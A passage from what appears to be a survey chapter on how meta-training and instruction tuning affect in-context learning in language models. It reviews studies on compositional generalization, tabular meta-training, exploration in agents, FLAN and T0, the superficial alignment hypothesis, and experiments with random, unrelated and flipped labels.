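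### Tasks that a model cannot memorize

Training could change the rules so often that recognition is not enough and the model has to read the rules from the prompt. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Han and Padó (2024) trained small models this way, without pretraining, to study compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts.

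One of the datasets Han and Padó used, SCAN, pairs commands with actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Its test commands combine familiar words in ways that differ as much as possible from the training commands. They joined up to 50 pairs in random order into a sequence and trained the model to predict each output after the first, instead of training on one pair at a time. In some runs they also shuffled the meanings of the output symbols between sequences. "Jump" might mean J in one sequence and R in the next, so a model that had memorized a meaning would often be wrong.

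On SCAN's three test splits, ordinary training of the same network got 21.8%, 25.6% and 19.7% of outputs exactly right. Training on sequences raised this to 60.4%, 53.3% and 50.7%. Shuffling the symbols as well raised accuracy to 71.2% and 74.8% on two splits but lowered it to 38.7% on the hardest. The results varied a lot between runs, and the method was less impressive on two other datasets. On COGS, which asks for the logical form of English sentences, it raised the network's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.7%, but a standard network of a different design had already reached 80%.

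In a follow-up test that bears more directly on memorization, Han and Padó replaced the solved examples in the prompt with examples from the test split, which were more informative about the new combinations. Models trained with shuffled symbols did better with these examples, at least for some numbers of them. Models trained with fixed symbols showed no clear benefit on the harder splits, even though they had also trained on sequences. Training on sequences may therefore not be enough if the model can succeed by memorizing.

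Sequence training also helped a pretrained model, GPT-2, which scored 84.7% on one SCAN split, compared with 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, these experiments all use rearrangements of a single dataset, and the ability to learn SCAN's rules from a prompt may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a larger model and far more tasks in *MachineLearningLM*. They generated about 3 million classification problems from random systems of equations in which some variables determine others. Each problem was a table of numbers, with up to 1,024 labelled rows (fewer if they didn't all fit) followed by 50 rows to label. They gave the columns no meaningful names and shuffled the label numbers. They trained only a small set of weights added to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 7 billion weights.

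Early in training, Dong and colleagues kept only those test rows that a random forest, a standard method combining many decision trees, had labelled correctly. This gave the model easier targets while it was getting started. They then tested it on real tables from areas such as finance, biology and healthcare:

| Labelled rows in the prompt | Qwen before | Qwen after | GPT-5 mini | Random forest |
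|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| 32 | 55.6% | 66.7% | 60.2% | 68.0% |
| 128 | 58.6% | 72.0% | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| 512 | 60.1% | 75.3% | 62.5% | 77.7% |

The gain with eight rows could partly reflect practice with an unusual format. The steeper rise from 8 to 512 rows is more informative. Those extra rows added 8.3 points before training and 16.9 afterwards, so the trained model gained about twice as much from them. Since neither the wording nor the labels revealed the rule, the model had to find it in the pairing of rows and labels. By Pan and colleagues' test this is task learning, and it is much stronger evidence of improved learning than MetaICL's scores.

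The improvement is also specialized. TabICL, a model built only for tables, still scored higher with 512 rows, at 80.9%. Dong and colleagues found that their model kept its general knowledge but did not show that it got better at learning from examples of translation or reasoning.

### Smooth and jagged functions

Practice can also change a model's prior over tasks, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible task before it sees any examples of the current one. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* that this can happen without training. They put several learning tasks one after another in the same prompt, and the model learned the later ones better. The earlier tasks had changed its prior, but that change lasts only as long as the prompt. Meta-training can build a similar change into the weights.

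Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, studied such expectations using functions from one number to another. They sampled the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called a kernel determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. The squared exponential kernel gives points a distance d apart a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ) and produces very smooth curves. The Matérn ½ kernel gives them a correlation of exp(−d/ℓ) and produces jagged curves. Increasing the length scale ℓ makes the outputs at distant points more alike.

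The prompt listed up to 49 pairs of numbers, each an input and its output, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. With enough examples, the errors of untuned Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters approached those of a statistical method that had been given the right kernel. The models did much better than copying the output of the example with the nearest input.

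To find out what kinds of function the models tended to predict, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels. The predictions seemed to fit jagged functions best, so the researchers chose smooth functions with ℓ = 8 for training. But they acknowledge that the method is biased. Kernels for jagged functions allow a wider spread of outputs, so even predictions from a smooth Gaussian process scored better under a jagged kernel. Correcting for this bias partly removed the models' apparent tendency toward jagged functions. The bias matters less when the same kernel is used to compare a model before and after training.

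Some models were trained by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded predictions close to the true output. Both methods reduced the error on new functions and brought it closer to the statistical method's.

Supervised tuning tended to make the model's predictions for jagged functions less probable than the untuned model's, while reinforcement learning improved predictions for both smooth and jagged functions. The numbers below give the average log-probability, under the smooth kernel, of the 8-billion-weight model's predictions after 2,000 steps, where less negative is better.

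| Functions in the test | Untuned | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

For jagged functions, this score measures agreement with a predictor that expects smooth ones, so it does not directly measure accuracy. The larger 14-billion-parameter model's score on jagged functions also fell after supervised training, from −3,310 to −5,750. Its score on smooth functions fell slightly under this kernel, from −3,500 to −3,690, but improved under kernels with shorter length scales.

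Akata and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning makes a model memorize its training data, while reinforcement learning leads it to learn something more general. But the test functions were new and the supervised model improved on the smooth ones, so it may instead have learned to expect smoothness too strongly. It would then need fewer examples to learn a smooth function and more to learn a jagged one, much as the monkeys trained on colour were slow to learn about shape. Testing it with many more examples of each jagged function would help distinguish the two explanations, because enough data should overcome a wrong expectation.

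### Practising one use of the prompt

Yang and colleagues found a different limit when they trained models for their test, which distinguishes copying from composition. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows some combinations, and the model must produce one that was not shown. The right answer for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings from the nearest example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um".

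A small model learned to produce the missing combination from artificial documents that defined such endings and then asked about them. It did not learn to do so from a billion further tokens of natural passages that defined a term and later used it. Penalising the attention heads that favoured copying reduced copying, but the model still could not construct the right answer.

In another experiment, the researchers rewrote real documents as exercises in applying definitions. A model trained on these exercises became more accurate on three unfamiliar classification datasets whose prompts gave the labels made-up or swapped meanings, but it did not improve on the word endings. The training helped with new material that required the same use of the prompt, but not with a different use that also depended on definitions. Meta-training may therefore produce several separate skills, and a gain on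 one kind of prompt is weak evidence of a gain on another.

### Practising exploration

In all these experiments, someone else has chosen the examples. An agent acting in an environment has to produce its own, and it may need to try actions with uncertain outcomes to get useful information. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model to do this by rewarding it over several attempts at the same task.

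Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and the next prompt included both the attempt and the reflection. The training method credited each action with the rewards in its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward in the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward in the one after. A move that failed but revealed something useful could therefore become more probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning treated the attempts as independent, so it gave such a move no credit.

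The table gives the share of tasks each model had solved by its first and third attempts. The ordinary method is the best of those tested. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Environment | Ordinary: first | Ordinary: third | Meta-trained: first | Meta-trained: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
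| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse on the first attempt but much better by the third, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have made the training look harmful. An untuned model that wrote similar reflections improved only from 5.5% to 9.8% in Minesweeper, so access to earlier attempts does not explain the improvement by itself.

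The training also helped with household tasks in a text-based simulation. After practising four kinds of task, the meta-trained model was tested on two new kinds. It solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary model, and 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new tasks shared a setting and many actions with the training tasks, and Jiang and colleagues leave completely new environments to future work.

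*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of training to settings with other agents, where a model also has to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The researchers rewarded only the last attempt and trained with a varied population of agents, so that the model would have to adjust its strategy in response to earlier rounds.

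## Instruction tuning on many tasks

Min and colleagues trained their multitask baseline without solved examples in the prompt, so the model had to infer each task from the input alone. Instruction tuning adds a written description of the task. In its simplest form, the prompt still has no examples, so the model is trained to follow descriptions instead of learning from examples. The effect of this training on in-context learning is harder to predict than the effect of meta-training.

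### Turning datasets into instructions

Researchers built the first instruction-tuning sets from existing datasets. For each dataset they wrote templates, which are pieces of text with gaps for the contents of an item. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, give this template for natural language inference:

> If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?

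Each item in an inference dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a numeric label: 0 if the hypothesis follows from the premise, 1 if it might or might not be true, and 2 if it contradicts the premise. The template also turns these labels into the answers "yes", "maybe" and "no". Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running on a beach", the hypothesis is "Some animals are outdoors" and the label is 0. The prompt could then be "If two dogs are running on a beach, is it also true that some animals are outdoors?", and the model is trained to answer "yes".

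Training lowers the loss on the answer only:

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_{t−1})

Here x is the whole prompt and y_1, y_2, ... are the tokens of the answer. The model takes the prompt as input but is not trained to produce it.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets to give the model different wordings of the same task. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion. For classification tasks, they listed the permitted answers in the prompt, since a model might otherwise split its probability among many ways of saying "yes". They took at most 30,000 items from any dataset and limited how often they sampled from the largest ones.

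Researchers test whether a model can follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks by leaving whole types of task out of training. A new natural language inference dataset would be an easy test for a model trained on other inference datasets, so Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by type. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without any data from that cluster. When they tested inference, they also left out paraphrase detection, which is similar.

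### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues made FLAN from a Google base model with 137 billion weights. With the best template for each dataset and no examples in the prompt, FLAN outscored zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. It did well on inference, question answering and translation. But it beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that involved completing a sentence or paragraph, where an instruction adds little because the task is already to continue a text.

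To test whether the instructions mattered, Wei and colleagues also tuned the model on bare inputs and answers, and on inputs preceded only by the task and dataset names. Both versions did much worse on the held-out clusters, so practice on many tasks does not by itself explain FLAN's results. But the model tuned on bare inputs had never seen an instruction before the test, so the unfamiliar prompts may have caused part of its low score.

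Sanh and colleagues developed a similar model, T0, with 11 billion weights at about the same time. They held four types of task out of training: natural language inference, choosing the end of a story or sentence, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, despite having about a sixteenth as many weights. Training with an average of 5.7 templates per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of the 11 and narrowed the spread of scores across differently worded prompts on 7.

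The two teams got different results for small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion weights, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues found that tuning helped a model with only 3 billion weights. They point out that their base model had a different design and had first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and that their templates were more varied. Later work with small models supports T0's result, but it used the same family of base models, so it cannot show which difference was responsible.

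### More tasks, with and without examples

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task has solved examples and a full definition. The definitions average 57 words, compared with about eight for FLAN's instructions.

Tk-Instruct, a model with 11 billion weights, was trained on prompts containing a task definition and two examples, then tested on 119 unfamiliar English tasks. Its answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, out of 100. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 and its base model 30.2, only slightly above the 28.5 obtained by copying the answer from a random example in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 45.0, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's preferences, scored 52.1. All the models received the same definitions and examples, so tuning clearly helped Tk-Instruct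 use such prompts, though it is less clear which part of the prompt it had learned to use.

A further experiment with a 3-billion-weight model helps here. Wang and colleagues varied what the prompts contained in training and in testing:

| Prompts in training | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
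| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Adding two examples to a definition raised the score by 12.2 points for the model trained on definitions and examples, but by only 1.4 points for the model trained on definitions alone. Training on instructions therefore gave the model little ability to use examples, and training on examples did not teach it to follow instructions. The experiment has no untuned model, so it does not show whether training on definitions made the model worse at using examples or just did not help.

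More tasks and larger models both helped. Performance on unfamiliar tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to 757 tasks. Adding more items per task stopped helping after 64. A smaller model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128.

In 2022 Google researchers combined the FLAN and T0 collections, Super-NaturalInstructions and other data into a set of 1,836 tasks. It included dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought examples, the last of which include the reasoning that leads to the answer. They used the set to tune PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights, and called the result Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM set records at the time. Researchers later tested it on examples with flipped (swapped) labels.

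In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied the same data with smaller models. On held-out tasks, performance kept rising with the number of training tasks, up to the full 1,836, for every model size except the smallest. On tasks in the training set, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models declined less.

Their most relevant finding concerns mixing prompts with and without examples. They expected training for one kind of prompt to harm performance on the other. The table compares a 3-billion-weight model trained on the full mixture with one trained without the few-shot prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 difficult tasks.

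| Training prompts | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, examples | BIG-Bench Hard, no examples | BIG-Bench Hard, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |

Adding examples to the MMLU prompt lowered the model's score by 8.6 points when its training had included no few-shot prompts, but raised it by 2.1 points when it had. Longpre and colleagues found that replacing as little as 5% of the training prompts with few-shot ones could also greatly improve zero-shot performance, and that the best share was between 10% and 90%. They say the benefit applies in every setting, but the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard was slightly higher without few-shot prompts in training.

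Models tuned on the original FLAN data, on an enlarged T0 collection and on Super-NaturalInstructions also did worse on MMLU when the prompt had examples. Super-NaturalInstructions includes examples in its prompts, so having some in training is evidently not always enough to prevent the drop. These results show that the effect of instruction tuning on the use of examples depends heavily on how developers lay out the training prompts. They do not prove that instruction tuning destroys in-context learning, since a model tuned only on short prompts may do badly on long ones for that reason alone.

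### Why a smaller benefit from examples is ambiguous

An instruction can show a tuned model the task and the form of the answer, so the model needs examples less. Wei and colleagues trained and tested a version of FLAN with up to 16 examples per prompt. The examples still helped in every task cluster, particularly in translation, question answering and turning structured data into text. Wei and colleagues think this was because the examples clarified the form of the output.

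Suppose a base model labels 50% of reviews correctly from an instruction alone and 90% when eight examples are added, while its tuned version scores 92% and 94% under the same conditions. The benefit of examples has fallen from 40 points to 2. The tuned model may still learn from examples just as well, but already get most of the same information from the instruction and have little room left to improve. Or it may have become worse at learning from examples. Its higher few-shot score doesn't show which explanation is right, because its zero-shot score was already above the base model's 90%.

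A better test would use tasks whose instructions do not reveal the rule, such as Pan and colleagues' classification with arbitrary symbols, and compare the base and tuned models as the number of examples grows. The original instruction-tuning experiments focused mostly on improving zero-shot performance and did not make this comparison.

### Does instruction tuning add ability?

Zero-shot performance may have improved because the model gained new abilities, or because it became easier to get the model to use abilities it already had. In 2023 a team led by Chunting Zhou proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The team had fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and found that it followed instructions well.

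Some of the strongest evidence for this view involves no training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes URIAL, a method that puts a carefully written general instruction and as few as three worked examples before every question to a base model. On strong base models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, the answers were rated better than those from versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, or with both fine-tuning and preference tuning.

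URIAL's examples were the same for every question, so they could not teach the model how to do each new task. They could only show it the style of a helpful answer and perhaps indicate that it should answer the question rather than continue it. This is task recognition, which suggests that much of tuning's contribution to ordinary conversation is recognition too. But a model that imitates a good assistant from three examples may not match a tuned model on difficult tasks.

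*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports that objection. The researchers tried to reproduce the effect of later training by giving base models only its superficial part, roughly the changes in wording. This made the answers safer and less toxic, but the base models still did worse than the fully trained ones on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The example answers also differed in ways that a change of wording could not explain.

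Part of the disagreement is about words. A model can contain an ability in the sense that some prompt or small adjustment would bring it out, or in the stronger sense that it performs well with almost no help. Critics of the hypothesis have shown that scores on many tasks keep rising over long periods of fine-tuning, and argue that this would not happen if the abilities were already there. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a measure of how much information it takes to adapt a model:

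C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

In this formula, T is a task, δ is a target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a computer program that can use the model. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training data or a small set of extra weights, so the measure puts evidence from prompting and fine-tuning on one scale. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

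Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that worked. Programs of up to 151 kilobytes could adapt models with 3 to 32 billion weights to perform strongly on some of the tasks they tried (mathematics, translation and following instructions). To get the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained, they typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Much shorter programs reached the same scores with post-trained models.

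These results partly support both views. A few kilobytes cannot hold much knowledge of mathematics, so most of what the short programs relied on must have come from pretraining. But post-training also seems to store a good deal of useful information in the weights, at least for the highest scores. The measured lengths are only upper limits, so a shorter program might get the same performance from a base model. They also do not show whether post-training changes how a model learns from a new prompt.

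### Tuned models against base models with examples

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the eliciting view by asking whether tuned models can do anything that base models given examples cannot. They trained 90 tuned versions of Llama-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral, with 7 billion. For the main comparison, they tuned each model on 20,000 items from 37 of FLAN's tasks. They then tested the tuned models on 21 tasks without examples, and the base models on the same tasks with solved examples in the prompt.

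The reported correlation between the two sets of scores is statistically significant for all three models. Tasks that were hard for the base model with examples also tended to be hard for the tuned model without them. In the published scores for the larger Llama model, the rank correlation across the 21 tasks is about 0.68, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both models.

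The most telling results come from six reasoning tasks that were unlike anything in the tuning data. These scores are for the same model:

| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Understanding strange stories | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
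| School mathematics | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Judging causes | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

The base model with examples scored slightly higher on all six. Both models did well on social situations and mathematics but scored at or near chance on three of the others. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not create fundamentally new abilities, and that pretraining sets the limits on what tuned models can do.

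They also trained a model to write its own examples of a task before answering, and then gave those examples to the base model. On social situations, the base model scored 54.1 with the generated examples, 63.7 with real examples and 36.9 with none. The tuned model could therefore often identify an unfamiliar task from its instruction well enough to write useful examples.

The overall correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two models would tend to score higher on the same tasks. Guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question but 14% on one with seven options, and translations have a separate scale. Even the base model without examples, which mostly guessed or failed to answer properly, has a rank correlation of about 0.46 with the tuned model. The similar results on the unfamiliar tasks are better evidence, though there are only six of these tasks.

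The similarity of the test task to the tuning tasks made a large difference. In another experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues varied the training data for the larger Llama model and tested it on two inference datasets. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Chance accuracy is 50% on QNLI and 33% on MNLI.

| Tuning data | QNLI | MNLI |
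|---|---|---|
| Text generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| All types except inference | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus the other inference dataset | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus the tested dataset instead | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| None (base model with examples) | 51.5 | 41.5 |

The model did better when the training tasks were closer to the test task, though the researchers caution that the trend is not statistically significant with so few tasks. One result in the table is a problem for their conclusion. After tuning on everything except inference, the model scored 66.3% on QNLI, while the base model with examples was close to chance, so tuning on other tasks helped where examples had not. A defender of the eliciting view could reply that some question-answering tasks in the tuning data resemble QNLI, and that better examples, or more of them, might have worked. The second reply is hard to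 refute because no experiment can try every prompt.

The tuned version of Mistral answered 1.9% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 62.3% for the base model with examples. The tuned version often added irrelevant text or marked every option with an emoji, which made its answers hard to score. Its low score therefore mainly reflects a failure of format and is little evidence of what the model could do.

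Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that language models only extrapolate from their pretraining data, and that fears of an existential threat from them are overstated. Experiments on models with at most 13 billion weights, tuned for a single pass over 20,000 items, cannot support such a broad claim. Released models now go through much longer and more varied post-training. The study also did not test how well its tuned models used examples, since the main comparison gave them none. Its results therefore help show what tuning adds to a model's abilities, but not how it affects in-context learning.

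### Recent comparisons on ordinary tasks

Comparisons of newer base models with their post-trained versions give mixed results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how common various characteristics are in real populations. In every model family, the post-trained model did as well as its base model or better, although all the scores were poor. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the post-trained versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on simple arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since "a" and "an" are very common in ordinary text and post-training includes a lot of mathematics.

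Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested 16 models, with up to a trillion weights, on school mathematics problems, with and without worked examples in the prompt. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 20 attempts was correct. With eight examples, the base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights solved 95.4% of the problems and the post-trained version solved 91.5%. Without examples, the base version solved 90.8% and the post-trained version about 58%. Kimi K2, a much larger model, showed a similar pattern.

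Here the post-trained models gained far more from examples than the base models did, which is the opposite of what their training on instructions would suggest. Munjal and colleagues think that post-training may make a model's reasoning more dependent on examples. However, they also generated the attempts differently. They started each of the base models' attempts with a different first token and then always took the most probable next one, but they drew the post-trained models' tokens at random. Using different first tokens encourages varied solutions, which helps when only one of 20 has to be right.

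Munjal and colleagues found less consistent results on clinical calculations. Without examples, the base version of Kimi K2 solved 76.2% and the post-trained version 70.1%, but DeepSeek-V3.1's post-trained version did better than its base version, 65.8% to 63.0%. Two different base models with 3 billion weights have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests a mistake in the data. Results also depended on the grading program. On a harder mathematics test, one program put a Qwen-3 base model 10.8 points ahead of its post-trained version, and another put it only 0.8 points ahead. They leave running both kinds of model with the same sampling method to future work, which would show how much of the post-trained models' large gain came from the examples.

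## Examples that contradict what the model expects

Ordinary few-shot tests cannot show whether a model learned a rule from its examples or only recognised a familiar task, because the model would call a good review "positive" either way. Researchers have distinguished these cases by changing the labels in the prompt. Their results suggest that instruction tuning can make a model better at learning unfamiliar labels but worse at accepting new uses of familiar ones.

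### Three ways to change the labels

Each of the last four columns in this table is a prompt, read from top to bottom. The model has to supply the label for the final review.

| Review | Ordinary labels | Random labels | Unrelated labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpar acting. | negative | positive | foo | positive |
| Beautiful film. | positive | positive | bar | negative |
| A dull sequel. | negative | negative | foo | positive |
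| Great fun. | positive | negative | bar | negative |
| Amazing. | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Random labels have nothing to do with the reviews, so there is no rule to learn. Unrelated labels follow the ordinary rule under new names, with "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Flipped labels also follow a consistent rule, but it contradicts the labels' usual meanings.

Suppose two models both label 90% of reviews correctly when given ordinary examples. One only recognises the task and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. The other only learns how the prompt pairs reviews with labels. If the tester marks their answers against the ordinary labels, counting "bar" as positive, their average scores would be roughly these:

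| Model | Random labels | Unrelated labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recognises the task | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Only learns the pairing | 50% | 90% | 10% |

With flipped labels, a score far below chance therefore shows that the model has learned the new rule. To get 90% of the reviews wrong, it has to tell good reviews from bad and consistently give the opposite label, a rule it could only have got from the examples. A model would score 50% by guessing, or by following the examples for half the reviews and the usual meaning of the words for the other half. A score near 50% means that the examples disrupted the model's usual answers, but not that it adopted the new rule.

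### The random-label study

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the random-label test to six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used each model in both the standard and the channel direction, with 16 examples per prompt. They tested most of the models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and the two largest on six.

Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When models predicted labels from inputs (the standard direction), using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random choices from the real labels.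 The models apparently needed the examples mainly to learn what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

One of the six models was MetaICL, which had been trained on sequences of examples from many tasks. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. In classification, it kept 92% of the improvement from correct examples even when every label was wrong. In the standard direction, it also kept 95% of that improvement when the prompt paired random sentences with labels chosen at random from the real set. Min and colleagues suggest that meta-training leads a model to use the simplest features of the examples, such as their format, and ignore the rest.

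This strengthens the suspicion that MetaICL's gains came mostly from better task recognition. Some caution is necessary, because if a model scores close to chance with correct labels, random labels can't lower its score much.

Min and colleagues went too far in also drawing the broader conclusion that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the test in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, using as many examples as would fit in the prompt and measuring the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Wherever ordinary examples had helped a model do better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse.

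Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why the earlier study missed this effect. Accuracy often stays the same when a model's probabilities change, and the effect grows with the number of examples. Larger models also react more strongly, but only one model in the earlier study had more than 20 billion weights. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 models a task that could not have been in their pretraining data, identifying which of two of the researchers had written a private message. The models learned to do this from examples, with accuracy well above chance.

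The results include two Falcon base models and their post-trained versions. On film reviews, random labels raised the loss by 0.34 for the 40-billion-parameter base model and by 0.25 for its post-trained version. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the increases were 0.20 and 0.13. The post-trained versions were also less affected on most other tasks where labels mattered a lot. They may have relied less on how inputs were paired with labels, although loss also depends on a model's confidence.

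### Unrelated and flipped labels

Random labels can show that a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but they give it no rule to follow. Wei and colleagues ran the other two tests in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Their seven classification tasks covered sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, subjectivity, question type, duplicate questions, inference and hate speech. By default, the prompts had 16 examples per class and no instructions. The researchers tested 18 models from five families on 100 items per task.

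One experiment flipped a growing share of the example labels but left the test labels unchanged. Small models' accuracy barely changed, even with every example label flipped. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell to about chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly gave the flipped answer.

Larger models were also better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar". Some mid-sized models could learn these labels but not flipped ones. On film reviews, one InstructGPT model's success rate was 74 points higher with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels. The model could evidently find the pattern in the examples, but not apply it when the meaning of the label words contradicted it.

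Models can still draw on pretraining in the test with unrelated labels, because the reviews keep their ordinary meaning. When Wei and colleagues also scrambled the meaning of the inputs by swapping every word for another, even the largest models scored no better than chance on almost all the datasets. They separately tested whether larger models' advantage extended to a task without words, in which each input was a list of 16 numbers and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of them passed a hidden threshold. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat chance by 19 points, which is harder to explain as recognition.

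Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Both come in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM did better on average, particularly at the smallest size. There it led by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM, though it was 28 points ahead on film reviews and 23 points behind on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

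Tuning had the opposite effect when labels were flipped. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when all the labels were flipped, while no Flan-PaLM model averaged below chance. Flan-PaLM stayed closer to the ordinary answers than PaLM did at every size and on every dataset in this comparison.

The comparison covered only five datasets, because one of the seven tasks had six classes and another had prompts too long for PaLM. Still, a model guessing between two labels on 500 items would almost always score between 45% and 55%, so chance cannot explain a score of 31%. PaLM had adopted the flipped rule to a considerable extent, though far from perfectly.

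Instruction tuning improved Flan-PaLM's ability to learn from examples when the labels had no relevant meaning, so it did not simply weaken that ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened both the learning of new mappings and the use of words' normal meanings, but the second more than the first. In Bayesian terms, tuning may have given the ordinary task such a high prior probability that 32 contrary examples could not outweigh it.

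The result may depend on the kind of instruction training. Text-davinci-002 comes from a family that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, yet it followed flipped labels more fully than any PaLM model. Wei and colleagues did not use InstructGPT to measure the effect of tuning because they could not tell whether the InstructGPT and GPT-3 families shared the same base models.

### Symbol tuning

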